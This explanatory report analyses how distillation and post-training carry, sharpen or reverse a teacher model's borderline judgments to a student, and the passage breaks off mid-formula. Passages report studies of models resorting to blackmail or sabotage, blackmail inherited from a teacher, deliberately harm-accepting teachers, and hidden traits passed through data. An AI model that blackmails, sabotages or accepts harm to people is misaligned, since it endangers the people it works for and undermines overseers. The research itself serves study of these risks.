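# Inheritance of Edge-Case Judgments When Models Are Trained on Other Models' Outputs

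## What it means for a student model to inherit a borderline judgment

Developers train many language models partly on text that other language models wrote. In this procedure, called distillation, a teacher model supplies the text and a student model learns from it. The student usually picks up what the developer wanted, such as better mathematics, but it may also pick up the teacher's habits in edge cases. An edge case is one that a rule or a value term like "harmful" does not clearly settle, so that careful judges disagree, or one model gives different verdicts when it answers the same request many times.

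Computer security has many borderline requests. For example, a user might give a model the source code of a program with a known flaw and ask for a proof of concept, a small input that demonstrates the flaw. Defenders need such demonstrations, and attackers can build on them. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in PHP, a language that runs on many web servers. A proof of concept for this flaw makes PHP crash, while a published attack on it gives the intruder a command line on the server. Three security experts scored 430 proof-of-concept requests on a four-step scale, according to how much of an attacker's work a correct answer would finish. Two experts gave the same score in only 52.5% of comparisons, though they agreed on whether a request was safe or risky in 82.4%.

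Suppose a teacher model receives one such request 100 times, writes the proof of concept 60 times and declines 40 times. These numbers are invented, but models do behave like this. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four small models 876 harmful requests, 20 times each, varying the random seed and temperature (which controls how random the word choice is). Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests did not always get the same type of response (refusal, partial answer or full answer). One request for a copyrighted passage got ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones. Some of this variation is noise from the model that classified the answers, and the tested models have only 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for larger systems.

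Judges can disagree about borderline cases even when they apply the same written rules. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that set two legitimate values against each other, such as a manager's request for a paragraph promising the board a 50% saving, with no caveats. They had three models judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's published specification for its models, and any two judges agreed about 70% of the time. Edge cases therefore often have no correct answer to score a student against, so a study of inheritance has to compare the student with its teacher.

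### How a teacher's verdict reaches the student

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned language. The most common form, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), raises the probability the model assigns to the tokens in a set of example answers.

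Distillation on sampled text is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on examples written by the teacher. Each example contains one answer, and so only one judgment. That answer may be a finished proof of concept or a polite refusal, but the example doesn't show that the teacher was split 60 to 40 between the two.

Distillation on probabilities preserves a teacher's 60 to 40 split between two verdicts. The student trains on soft labels, which record the teacher's probability for every possible verdict, rather than hard labels, which record only the chosen one. It minimises $-\sum_v p_T(v)\log p_S(v)$, where $v$ runs over the possible verdicts and $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and student give them. This sum is smallest when the student's probabilities are also split 60 to 40.

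In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes a version in which the penalty on each token is the logarithm of the student's probability minus the logarithm of the teacher's. If the whole answer were a single token, and the teacher helped 60% of the time and the student 90%, the penalty would be ln(0.9/0.6), about 0.41, when the student helps and ln(0.1/0.4), about −1.39, when it declines. A negative penalty is a reward, so training pushes the student to decline more often. The average penalty, the reverse KL divergence, reaches zero only when the student also helps 60% of the time.

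In principle, all three methods train the student to reproduce the teacher's own split between verdicts. Thinking Machines Lab points out that even sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution. But this helps only with many samples per case, and developers commonly draw one. Reverse KL is also "mode seeking", meaning it favours one specific behaviour over a spread across several. In an edge case, the student would presumably learn the teacher's majority verdict, at least if it is too small to match the teacher everywhere.

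Laboratories train models on the outputs of their own earlier models. In January 2026, Anthropic announced a new constitution for its model Claude, a document that sets out the values and behaviour the company wants. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that Claude uses the constitution to produce synthetic training data, including responses and rankings of possible responses, all of which can be used to train future versions. It did not say there how much of this data it uses.

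In the "difficult advice" pipeline described in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 drafted scenarios in which a user wants help with an ethically ambiguous problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. Claude then answered, and rewrote the answer using the relevant part of the constitution. The team fine-tuned models on the results. When they left out the rewriting, the fine-tuned model misbehaved in 19% of test scenarios, and they credit the rewriting with a nineteenfold reduction. Each training example contains a teacher's judgment on an edge case, but the tests measured whether the model itself would resort to blackmail or sabotage when tempted, not whether it would settle the copyright dispute the way its teacher had.

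### Kept, sharpened, flattened, reversed

For a given case, $p_T$ is the probability that the teacher gives a particular verdict, A, and $p_S$ is the probability that the student does, given the same wording and temperature. In the example, A is "write the proof of concept" and $p_T$ is 0.60.

A student with $p_S$ close to 0.60 has kept the judgment. If $p_S$ stays on the same side of 0.5 but moves further from it, say to 0.90, the student has sharpened the judgment. If $p_S$ is 0.52, the student has flattened it, leaning the same way but more weakly. If $p_S$ is 0.30, the student has reversed it. Drift is movement of the student's verdicts away from the teacher's over many cases, either in one direction or at random.

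How closely a student's rate must match the teacher's to count as inherited depends on the number of samples. With a hundred answers, an estimate of 0.60 typically varies by about five percentage points by chance, so it takes several hundred answers to distinguish a student that kept the teacher's rate of 0.60 from one that moved toward an even split, to 0.52.

Most studies report something coarser, which researchers call fidelity: how often the student gives the teacher's verdict on the same case, whether or not that verdict is right. On clear cases this works well. On edge cases it has an odd property. Draw one answer from each model, and the two verdicts match with probability

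$$p_T\,p_S + (1-p_T)(1-p_S).$$

If a teacher model helps with a borderline request 60% of the time, a student that copies it exactly will agree with it on 52% of independently sampled pairs of answers, while a student that always helps will agree on 60%. Measuring fidelity by comparing single answers therefore ranks the student that always helps above the exact copy.

$p_S$ also describes only one training run. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, separate the spread of answers within one student from the differences between students distilled independently. Ideally, each student's spread would match the teacher's, and the students would not differ from one another. They found that standard distillation, with one sampled response per prompt, narrows the spread within each student but leaves considerable differences between students. They studied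 linear regression, small neural networks and free-form question answering, so their results do not show what happens to verdicts. But the results suggest that two students of the same teacher could each give less varied verdicts than the teacher and still disagree with each other.

Totals show none of this. The table below shows how many times out of 100 each of three models helps with each of five requests. The figures are invented, and the requests resemble ones used by Larsen, Zhang and colleagues, Kutasov and colleagues, and Saebo and colleagues.

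| Request | Teacher | Student X | Student Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept for a known flaw | 60 | 80 | 40 |
| Story that makes teenage shoplifting look exciting, with no moral | 70 | 90 | 30 |
| Board paragraph promising a 50% saving, no caveats | 55 | 70 | 45 |
| Long passage from a copyrighted book | 35 | 5 | 65 |
| Advice on getting round an oversight rule at work | 30 | 5 | 70 |
| **All 500 answers** | **250** | **250** | **250** |

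On each of the five requests, student X gives the teacher's usual verdict more consistently than the teacher does, while student Y usually gives the opposite verdict. The teacher and both students still refuse half the time overall, so comparing only their refusal rates would make both students look like perfect copies of the teacher.

Two models can score almost the same while refusing different requests. Saebo and colleagues combine correct compliance and correct refusal into one score, on which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.555 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.554. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request for a proof of concept or a full attack, and its score came from requests for explanation. Opus 4.8 helped more often, both when it should have and when it should not have. All of both models' refusals came from content filters that the provider runs around the model. A student trained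 on the model's own probabilities would never be exposed to the filter's verdicts, because they are not part of those probabilities.

*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026), a position paper, uses the term "retention assumption" for the belief that a student which matches its teacher on the main score has kept the capability behind it. The paper argues that a match on one measure does not imply a match on others. The problem is worse for edge cases, because even on the right measure, a matching average can hide cases where the student reverses the teacher's judgment.

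### Agreement without inheritance

Suppose a study compares case by case and finds teacher and student both at 0.60 on the proof of concept. This match doesn't prove inheritance, because both models may have been trained on much the same internet text in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The student may already have been at 0.60 before it was trained on the teacher's outputs. One remedy is to measure the student before that training as well.

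Comparing a trained student with its untrained version is not enough to show inheritance, because almost any fine-tuning shifts a model's behaviour. Tang and Yen (2026) provide an example in *Imprinting*. They made two altered copies of one teacher, Qwen3-32B, one that leaned towards accepting a risk of human harm for a business goal and one that leaned towards avoiding it. The original and both copies answered the same ordinary science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the questions that all three could answer correctly. They then trained separate students on each teacher's answers and tested the students on management dilemmas.

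In one setup, another model reworded the teacher's answers before the student, Granite-4.1-8B, learned from them. The student's rate of avoiding harm rose by 29 percentage points with the harm-avoiding teacher, 18 with the unaltered teacher, and 7 with the harm-accepting teacher. Relative to the unaltered teacher, the harm-accepting teacher lowered the rate by about 11 points. Someone who compared its student only with the untrained model would miss this effect and conclude that the teacher had made the student more careful.

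A study therefore needs two controls: the student before training, and a student of a contrasting teacher, trained on the same prompts in the same way. Dividing the gap between the two students by the gap between their teachers then shows how much of the teachers' difference was passed on. Suppose the teachers help at rates of 0.60 and 0.20, and their students at 0.70 and 0.50. Only half of the teachers' difference has reached the students. The rest of the result comes from a leaning towards help that both students share, which makes the student of the more helpful teacher look sharpened.

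In an informal research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team swapped teachers to test three rival explanations for unwanted traits in Gemini models. A trait might be so deeply set in pretraining that any later data would bring it out, the prompts might cause it regardless of who answers them, or it might come from the teacher's answers. The team fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts in each run, but with answers from a different source. Blackmail in a contrived test scenario and disbelief that the year is 2026 both depended on the teacher. Expressions of distress after repeated criticism hardly changed with the teacher, so a student resembling its teacher on that trait would not be evidence of inheritance. On the other two traits, students followed their teachers in direction but not in degree, doubting the date less often and blackmailing more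 often than their teachers did.

### How directly the evidence bears on edge cases

The most direct evidence would come from giving a teacher and its student the same ambiguous requests many times, with both controls in place, and comparing their answers. Larsen and Zhang and colleagues measured behaviour on suitable requests, but they compared finished models, and neither study trained one model on another's answers.

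Tang and Yen's management dilemmas are value conflicts that closely resemble edge cases, since each option gives up something a reasonable person would want to keep. But Tang and Yen report a share across the whole set of dilemmas, which can move by ten points while individual verdicts change in both directions.

A model's opinions are less direct evidence of its borderline judgments, because stating a view doesn't require the model to decide whether to do what someone asks. Survey questions about contested policies are attractive because they have no agreed answer, but the views a model states in response may predict little about how it would make that decision.

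Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that a student model can acquire a teacher's liking for owls from number sequences alone, an effect they call subliminal learning. A preference can therefore pass to a student through data in which no reader would notice it. But a simple preference involves no weighing of considerations, so the result doesn't establish whether a 60 to 40 judgment about a security request would pass to a student in the same way.

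Studies of copied classification errors are the furthest from edge cases in subject, though their methods are often the best. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) concerns particle physics, where classifiers sort the sprays of particles from a collision by what produced them. For each spray, the study compares the probabilities given by a teacher, a distilled student, and the same student trained without a teacher. Distillation brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's in all 30 pairings, reducing the gap by more than half on average, and the mistakes a student inherited were its own teacher's. These are mistakes about a fact, because each spray has a true origin, whereas experts who disagree over a proof of concept have no such fact to check against.

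## How a borderline judgment is turned into training data

A student model learns from the developer's record of the teacher's answers, and some common recording methods change the verdict before training begins. The teacher in the earlier example writes the proof of concept (verdict A) 60% of the time and declines (verdict B) 40% of the time. Suppose a developer collects its answers to many requests with the same split. The table shows the weight verdict A gets in the training data under six recording methods. The figures are original calculations, not results from a study.

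| Recording method | Weight on verdict A |
|---|---|
| Soft labels | 0.60 |
| One answer sampled at temperature 1 | 0.60 |
| Majority of five sampled answers | 0.68 |
| One answer sampled at temperature 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Sampled answers that pass a judge, which accepts A 90% of the time and B 60% | 0.69 |
| Always the likeliest answer | 1.00 |

If a model refuses a borderline request 40% of the time, soft labels and sampling at temperature 1 both preserve that split across the whole collection. But a developer who samples only one answer to the request has a 40% chance of recording only the refusal.

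Soft labels are large because the teacher gives a probability to each of tens of thousands of tokens at every step, so developers often keep only the few most likely tokens. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) found that discarding the others can itself change how widely the student spreads its probabilities. The effect depends on whether the teacher or the student picks the tokens to keep, and on whether the developer groups the rest together or drops them.

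### Temperature, voting and judges

Sampling at temperature $t$ raises each probability to the power $1/t$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For two verdicts, the new probability of A is

$$\frac{p^{1/t}}{p^{1/t}+(1-p)^{1/t}}.$$

A temperature of 0.5 squares the teacher's probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. Probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 become 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to 0.69 and 0.31. A judgment of 0.52 moves only to 0.54. As the temperature approaches zero, any probability above 0.5 approaches 1 (last row of the table).

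The formula treats each verdict as a single token, but real answers can open in many ways. Low temperature favours the most common wording, which may belong to the minority verdict. Suppose the teacher's helpful answers start with one of three words, each with probability 0.20, while its refusals always start with "Sorry", with probability 0.40. At temperature 0.5, the share of helpful answers falls from 60% to 43%. A developer who always takes the most likely first word gets only refusals, even though the teacher usually helps.

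Voting has no such problem with wording, as long as the developer counts verdicts and not exact texts. If the teacher answers five times and the developer keeps the majority verdict, A wins whenever it comes up three, four or five times:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{5-k}\approx 0.68.$$

With 25 answers the figure is 0.85, and with 101 it is about 0.98. Voting is a sensible way to remove occasional errors on a mathematics problem, but the minority answers on an edge case aren't errors, and discarding them removes the evidence that the teacher was uncertain.

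A judge is a second model that selects which of the teacher's answers enter the training data. If it accepts verdict A with probability $a$ and verdict B with probability $b$, the share of A among the accepted answers is $pa/(pa+(1-p)b)$. With the rates in the table, that share is 0.54/0.78, or 0.69. A judge that accepted both verdicts at the same rate would leave the share at 0.60.

Temperature 0.5 and this judge happen to give the same result when the teacher helps 60% of the time, but they affect other requests differently. If the teacher helps with a request only 45% of the time, the lower temperature reduces that to 40%, while the judge raises it to 55% and reverses the verdict. Lowering the temperature exaggerates the teacher's existing tendency, whereas a judge adds a tendency of its own, which a careless study would attribute to the teacher.

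### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The training objective can also alter a judgment that the data recorded faithfully. On-policy distillation normally minimises the reverse KL divergence described earlier. Training on soft labels or sampled text amounts to minimising forward KL divergence, which swaps the roles of teacher and student:

$$\sum_v p_T(v)\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}.$$

Forward KL heavily penalises a student for giving almost no probability to outputs the teacher often produces, while reverse KL penalises it for often producing outputs to which the teacher gives almost no probability.

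In a single case with two possible answers, a student that can assign any probability ends at the teacher's 0.60 with either measure. Zucchet and Linderman explain that, in general, the two measures have the same optimum and give nearly the same updates close to it, so the choice between them matters only when the student starts far from the teacher or can't reproduce the teacher's probabilities.

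Suppose a small student can't distinguish the proof-of-concept request, which the teacher answers 60% of the time, from a harmless one that the teacher answers 98% of the time, and has to use one probability of answering for both. Forward KL is lowest at 0.79, the average of the teacher's two probabilities. Reverse KL is lowest at 0.90, which comes from averaging their log odds. Both objectives turn the teacher's 60 to 40 judgment into a stronger preference for answering, and reverse KL strengthens it more. If the student instead confused the edge case with a request that the teacher refuses 98% of the time, the probability of answering would be 0.31 under forward KL and 0.15 under reverse KL, so the student would usually refuse a request that the teacher usually answers.

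This example also shows that average uncertainty can mislead. Researchers usually measure a model's uncertainty as entropy, which for two options runs from 0 bits (certainty) to 1 bit (an even split). Zucchet and Linderman prove that a converged student trained with forward KL has a higher average entropy than its teacher, by exactly the divergence that remains. In the example with the harmless request, average entropy is 0.56 bits for the teacher, 0.74 for the forward-KL student and 0.48 for the reverse-KL student. The forward-KL student is less certain than its teacher on average but more certain about the edge case.

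Zucchet and Linderman separated the effects of the objective and the text by distilling larger Qwen3 models into one with 0.6 billion parameters, using mathematics problems. They tried each objective on both the teacher's text and the student's. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it in every combination. Training on the student's own text raised entropy slightly, with an effect a third to a half as large as the objective's. The loss of variety in on-policy distillation therefore comes from reverse KL, not from training on the student's own text.

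*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (Luong, Tran and Chen, 2026) splits reverse KL into two parts. The first compares how much probability the student and the teacher give to a target token, with all other tokens grouped together. The second compares how they divide the remaining probability among those other tokens, weighted by how much probability the student gives them in total. The student can therefore shrink the second part by making the target token more likely. This keeps pushing the target token's probability up even after it matches the teacher's, and the push stops only when the student also matches how the teacher divides probability among the other tokens.

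With only two possible tokens, there is no probability to divide among different wordings, so the push disappears, as in the two-way case above. But a real refusal can open with many different words. If the teacher's helpful answers all began with the same token, reverse KL could push a student past 0.60 just because its mix of refusal wordings was wrong.

In Luong and colleagues' tests on instruction-following data, students trained with reverse KL had an average confidence of 0.91, higher than their teacher's, while those trained with forward KL averaged 0.75. The share of distinct two-word sequences in the students' text was 0.600 after reverse KL and 0.755 after forward KL, but a second measure of variety hardly differed.

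*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) comes closer to edge cases because it examines tokens where the teacher is unsure. It reports that 18.5% of the teacher's tokens had an entropy of at least 1.0, compared with 6.8% of the student's after training with reverse KL. But uncertainty about a token is often uncertainty about wording, and a student could lose much of that without changing any verdict.

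Other results conflict. In *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation* (2026), entropy surged and then fell almost to zero under reverse KL but stayed stable under forward KL. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026), reverse KL kept entropy stable, while training with forward KL collapsed. The second paper attributes the collapse to forward KL making the student cover every way the teacher might continue the student's own unfinished text.

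Part of the damage may also come from how developers estimate reverse KL. According to *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026), computing it exactly requires the teacher's full set of probabilities at every step, which takes so many computing resources that developers often score only the token the student sampled. This estimate is right on average but noisy, and the noise can reduce variety and make entropy collapse early. So reverse KL makes sharpening more likely, especially in a small student, but the size of the effect depends on training details that published descriptions of a model may well leave out.

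### An older argument for faithful sampling

Before distillation of language models became routine, machine-learning researchers already worried about models exaggerating their training data. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) imagined pictures of female healthcare workers that don't show whether each is a doctor or a nurse, in a dataset with twice as many nurses as doctors. A classifier that always gives its best guess labels every new picture "nurse", which maximizes accuracy but leaves no doctors in the labels. A classifier that samples its answers labels two thirds of the pictures "nurse", which preserves the ratio.

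They then proved a limit on how far bias can grow when developers keep retraining on a mixture of human labels and the previous model's labels. Here, bias means an average over all the labels, such as the share of nurses. Suppose each model's bias differs from that of its training data by at most $\delta$, and each round adds $m$ human labels and $k$ model labels. The total amplification then never exceeds

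$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta,$$

however many rounds there are. If 80% of the new labels come from the model, the limit is $5\delta$. A model that samples faithfully has a small $\delta$, so its bias stays bounded near the starting level.

Taori and Hashimoto's experiments mostly agree with the theory. On a set of image categories where 70% of the people were labelled female, the first trained model predicted "female" 90% of the time, and further rounds raised this to nearly 100%. They also had GPT-2, an early language model, complete sentences over 13 rounds, and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. With nucleus sampling, which draws from the likeliest tokens that together hold 90% of the probability, the average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6. With beam search, which looks for the single most probable text, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, past the theoretical limit. At the 90% threshold,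 nucleus sampling would leave a 60 to 40 split between two tokens unchanged, but with a 95 to 5 split it would always pick the likelier token.

One of their remedies, surprisingly, was to overtrain GPT-2 until it nearly memorised its examples. Beam search then ended at 0.8 quotation marks instead of 5.7, probably because a model that has memorised individual labels reproduces their mix across similar cases, even if it always gives its most likely answer. A student trained on verdicts could similarly memorise one sampled answer for each of a hundred similar requests, firmly helping with 60 and firmly refusing the other 40. Its overall rate would match the teacher's, as the bound guarantees, but it would be certain about every request where the teacher was unsure.

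### Training on a controlled mixture of opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the split in the training data and measured how it affected the trained model. Their questions came from OpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each pair, they kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. This left 200 questions on party, 156 on education and 104 on religion.

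Liu and colleagues used half of the questions in each set for training, with 25 reworded versions of each question. They call these questions covered and the other half uncovered. They built eleven versions of the training data, in which the first group's answer was the correct one in 0% to 100% of examples, in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained the base models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B on these versions.

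Every model started with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Some then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a chosen answer relative to a rejected one, or group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In this experiment's GRPO stage, the model wrote eight answers to each question and a rule scored them. Training then made answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely and the others less likely. The rule rewarded answers that matched the choice of one group, which was drawn anew each time in proportion to the mixture. Combining the methods gave five training paths. Only the last stage of each path used the uneven mixture, and earlier stages used a balanced one.

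The agreement score is the number of questions on which the model's most likely answer matches the first group's, divided by the number on which it matches either group's. The amplification score is how much further the agreement score is from 0.5 than the first group's share of the training answers is, on the same side. If 70% of the training answers are Democratic and the model gives the Democratic answer to 85 questions and the Republican answer to 15, agreement is 0.85 and amplification is 15 percentage points. The table averages Liu and colleagues' amplification scores over the three models and three pairs of groups.

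| Training path | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |

On covered questions, 44 of the 45 combinations of path, model and group pair amplified the imbalance. The effect persisted when Liu and colleagues changed the random seed or the prompt, mixed in general training data, or started from models that could already follow instructions. On uncovered questions, the models still shifted towards the group that dominated the training data, but by less than expected from the mixture. The shift was clearest for mixtures between 30% and 70% and levelled off outside that range. A lopsided set of verdicts therefore also affects cases outside the data, but mostly without amplification.

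DPO's formula predicts strong amplification. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$, the parameter that controls how far the model may move from its starting point, to 0.1. If a model starts from an even split and trains all the way to the optimum, its odds of giving verdict A become $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the share of comparisons that favour A. This is the temperature formula again, with a temperature of 0.1. If 60% of comparisons favour A, the trained model would give A about 98% of the time, though real training usually stops well short of the optimum.

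GRPO should in principle sharpen too, since always giving the more common answer earns the highest average reward. Liu and colleagues suggest that it had less effect because when all eight answers choose the same option, their scores barely differ, which leaves the model little to learn from. DPO makes a model very confident, which would explain why GRPO had the least effect when it came after DPO. If so, weak amplification is a sign that the model learned little in the last stage, not that it copied the mixture well.

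The effect was weaker when models reasoned before answering. For these models, the SFT and DPO examples included reasoning in favour of the assigned answer, and during GRPO the model wrote its own. Agreement then roughly followed the mixture on covered questions and changed less with it on uncovered ones. Liu and colleagues found that the models were still almost fully confident in the answers they gave after reasoning.

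These scores overstate how much the models sharpened individual judgments. The agreement score counts only the model's most likely option, so a student that copied a 70 to 30 split perfectly on every question would score 1.0 and appear to have amplified it by 30 points. When Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the models' full probabilities, amplification on covered questions remained but shrank on every path, most after SFT alone. That version compares the model with the survey groups' actual spread of answers. Because the two groups' spreads were similar on many questions, a student that faithfully copied a 70 to 30 split could still look more partisan than the groups themselves.

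Their measurements of confidence, on a scale from 0 (all options equally likely) to 1 (certainty), are more informative about edge cases. When the training data was evenly balanced between the two groups, confidence was below 0.25 after SFT alone and above 0.9 after DPO followed by GRPO. On a question with two options, 0.25 corresponds to a split of about 79 to 21, and 0.9 to about 99 to 1. DPO followed by GRPO had the lowest amplification score, but it produced models that were nearly certain of each answer even though their training data favoured neither group. These models agreed with the two groups about equally often because they gave one group's answer on some questions and the other's on the rest.

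The labels in this experiment are the most common answers of survey groups, not verdicts sampled from a teacher. For a single question the difference may not matter, because a 70 to 30 mix of labels is the same training data whether it came from two groups or from one model that answers inconsistently. But it matters across questions, because Democratic answers follow a pattern that a model can learn and extend, while a teacher's inconsistent verdicts on unrelated security requests may follow no pattern. Liu and colleagues used models as teachers in a separate test with unrelated tasks, and they also tried to remove the preferences by further training.

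### A student with narrower habits

Software engineering provides evidence from a real student model and its teacher. In *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) compared coding agents, models that fix software by searching files, editing them and running tests. One agent, the student SWE-agent-LM-32B, was trained by supervised fine-tuning on records of its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at work. Oderinwale reduced 284 runs by the teacher and 498 by the student to sequences of standard actions, then measured how evenly each model spread its choices across those actions.

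The student used every action the teacher used, but the entropy of its choices was 0.41 bits lower, which is equivalent to choosing among about a quarter fewer equally likely actions. The student's action pattern was also close to its teacher's, at a distance of 0.25, compared with roughly 0.52 between models of the same family from different generations.

This fits with sharpening but doesn't establish it. Oderinwale studied only one teacher-student pair and didn't compare the student with Qwen2.5-32B, the model it was fine-tuned from, which might already have favored a narrow range of actions. The measure also pools actions from every stage of every task, so a student can score lower by running tests more often overall, without choosing any more consistently at the points where its teacher's choices were split between two reasonable next steps.

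## How closely students copy their teachers case by case

For each input, a classifier gives a probability for every label in a fixed set, so researchers can read $p_T$ and $p_S$ for each item without sampling hundreds of answers. This is why most of the item-by-item evidence on copying comes from classifiers, and much of it is older than today's language models.

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name. One of its experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Every 2 has the same hard label, but a teacher's soft labels also show which 2s look like 3s. For example, a teacher might give one 2 a one in a million chance of being a 3 and a one in a billion chance of being a 7, and give another 2 the opposite.

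Probabilities this small would barely affect training, so Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature of both models. At a temperature of 20, the 3's probability relative to the 2's rises from one in a million to about 0.50, and the 7's from one in a billion to about 0.35. A small network trained on the true labels alone made 146 errors on the test digits. When it was also trained to match the teacher's soft labels at this temperature, it made 74, close to the teacher's 67.

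They then removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student still recognised most 3s in the test set, making 206 errors in total, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities on images of other digits. Most of its errors occurred because its bias for the label 3, a constant added to that label's score, was much too low. Raising the bias by 3.5, which multiplies the odds of answering "3" by 33, cut the errors to 109, with only 14 on threes. A student trained only on 7s and 8s got 47.3% of the test digits wrong, and a similar correction reduced this to 13.2%.

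So the student had learned how strongly each digit resembles a 3, but not how strong the resemblance must be before the teacher calls it a 3. Similarly, a student might rank requests from harmless to harmful exactly as its teacher does but use a different cutoff, which would reverse many borderline verdicts in the same direction.

### Students that could match their teachers but don't

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured fidelity as top-1 agreement, the share of test items on which student and teacher choose the same label as most likely. Agreement exceeded 99% with a small network and plenty of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, a student with the same ResNet-56 architecture as its teacher agreed with it on fewer than 80% of test images, even with extra synthetic images to learn from.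 When the teacher was a group of five such networks, the best of many training recipes reached 86% agreement.

Even these figures overstate how much the students copied. Stanton and colleagues also compared the original teacher with students trained on an unrelated teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did, because good classifiers agree wherever they are both right.

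The main obstacle to closer agreement was optimization, the step-by-step search for good weights. In a simpler test with the smaller ResNet-20, teacher and student agreed on only 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83.3% after 5,000 passes, at least ten times the usual number. A lack of capacity can't explain the disagreement, since a student with the teacher's architecture could in principle have the teacher's exact weights. More varied training data helped only a little.

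Stanton and colleagues then started students from a blend of the teacher's final weights and random ones. Students disagreed considerably with the teacher when its weights made up 25% or less of the blend, but agreement approached 100% at 37.5%. Starting students from the weights the teacher had before training made no difference. A language model trained from an earlier version's weights may therefore copy that version more closely than an unrelated student would, but these experiments were mostly on images and didn't test that.

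More recently, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) studied students that shared their teacher's architecture and varied the amount of training data. Agreement was again always below 100%, but the students that gained most from distillation also tended to agree most with their teachers.

### Why edge cases are the hardest to copy

A single agreement figure doesn't show which verdicts changed, but simple arithmetic suggests that they should mostly be borderline. Suppose a student copies the teacher's log odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, with a random error that is equally likely to go either way. The student reverses the teacher's majority verdict when the error pushes the log odds towards zero ($p = 0.5$) and is larger than the teacher's distance from zero. The table, calculated for this report, gives the chance of a reversal for normally distributed errors with two different standard deviations.

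| Teacher's probability of verdict A | Error of 0.5 | Error of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 44% | 47% |
| 0.60 | 21% | 34% |
| 0.75 | 1.4% | 14% |
| 0.90 | under 0.001% | 1.4% |
| 0.98 | under 0.001% | 0.005% |

A given shift in log odds also changes the probability most when it is near 0.5. Lowering the log odds by 0.5 turns 0.60 into 0.48, but turns 0.98 only into 0.97. However, counting reversals overstates the change in the closest cases. A student that moves from 0.52 to 0.48 has reversed the verdict but changes only four answers in a hundred. The count also misses large changes that leave the verdict the same, so a student that moves from 0.60 to 0.95 is counted as agreeing perfectly.

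Training does little to prevent reversals, because it adds no penalty when the student's rate of helping crosses 50%. If the teacher helps with the proof of concept 60% of the time and the student 48%, the forward KL divergence is 0.029. If the teacher helps with a harmless request 98% of the time and the student 90%, it is 0.051. Training would therefore penalize the second student more, even though only the first has reversed the teacher's usual verdict.

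Borderline items are also rare in most training sets, so a student gets little information about where the teacher's boundary lies. *COFFEQA* (2026) reports that distilling language models on a few examples works worst for questions where the teacher only slightly prefers its answer. One remedy is to add counterfactuals, which are versions of an example altered just enough to change the verdict. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) gives a two-dimensional demonstration in which a student trained on half as many ordinary examples plus their counterfactuals followed the teacher's boundary more closely than one trained on ordinary examples alone.

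The best tests of the arithmetic come from compression, in which developers shrink a finished model, for example by storing its weights less precisely. The compressed model is a slightly altered copy of the original rather than a student, but its verdicts should change in the same places as a student's. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that a compressed language model can keep its accuracy while many individual answers flip, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

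Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 language models with the originals. A decision here is the model's likeliest next token, and its margin is the gap in log probability between the two likeliest tokens. For small disturbances,

$$\text{share of decisions that flip} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho(0)\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta g|,$$

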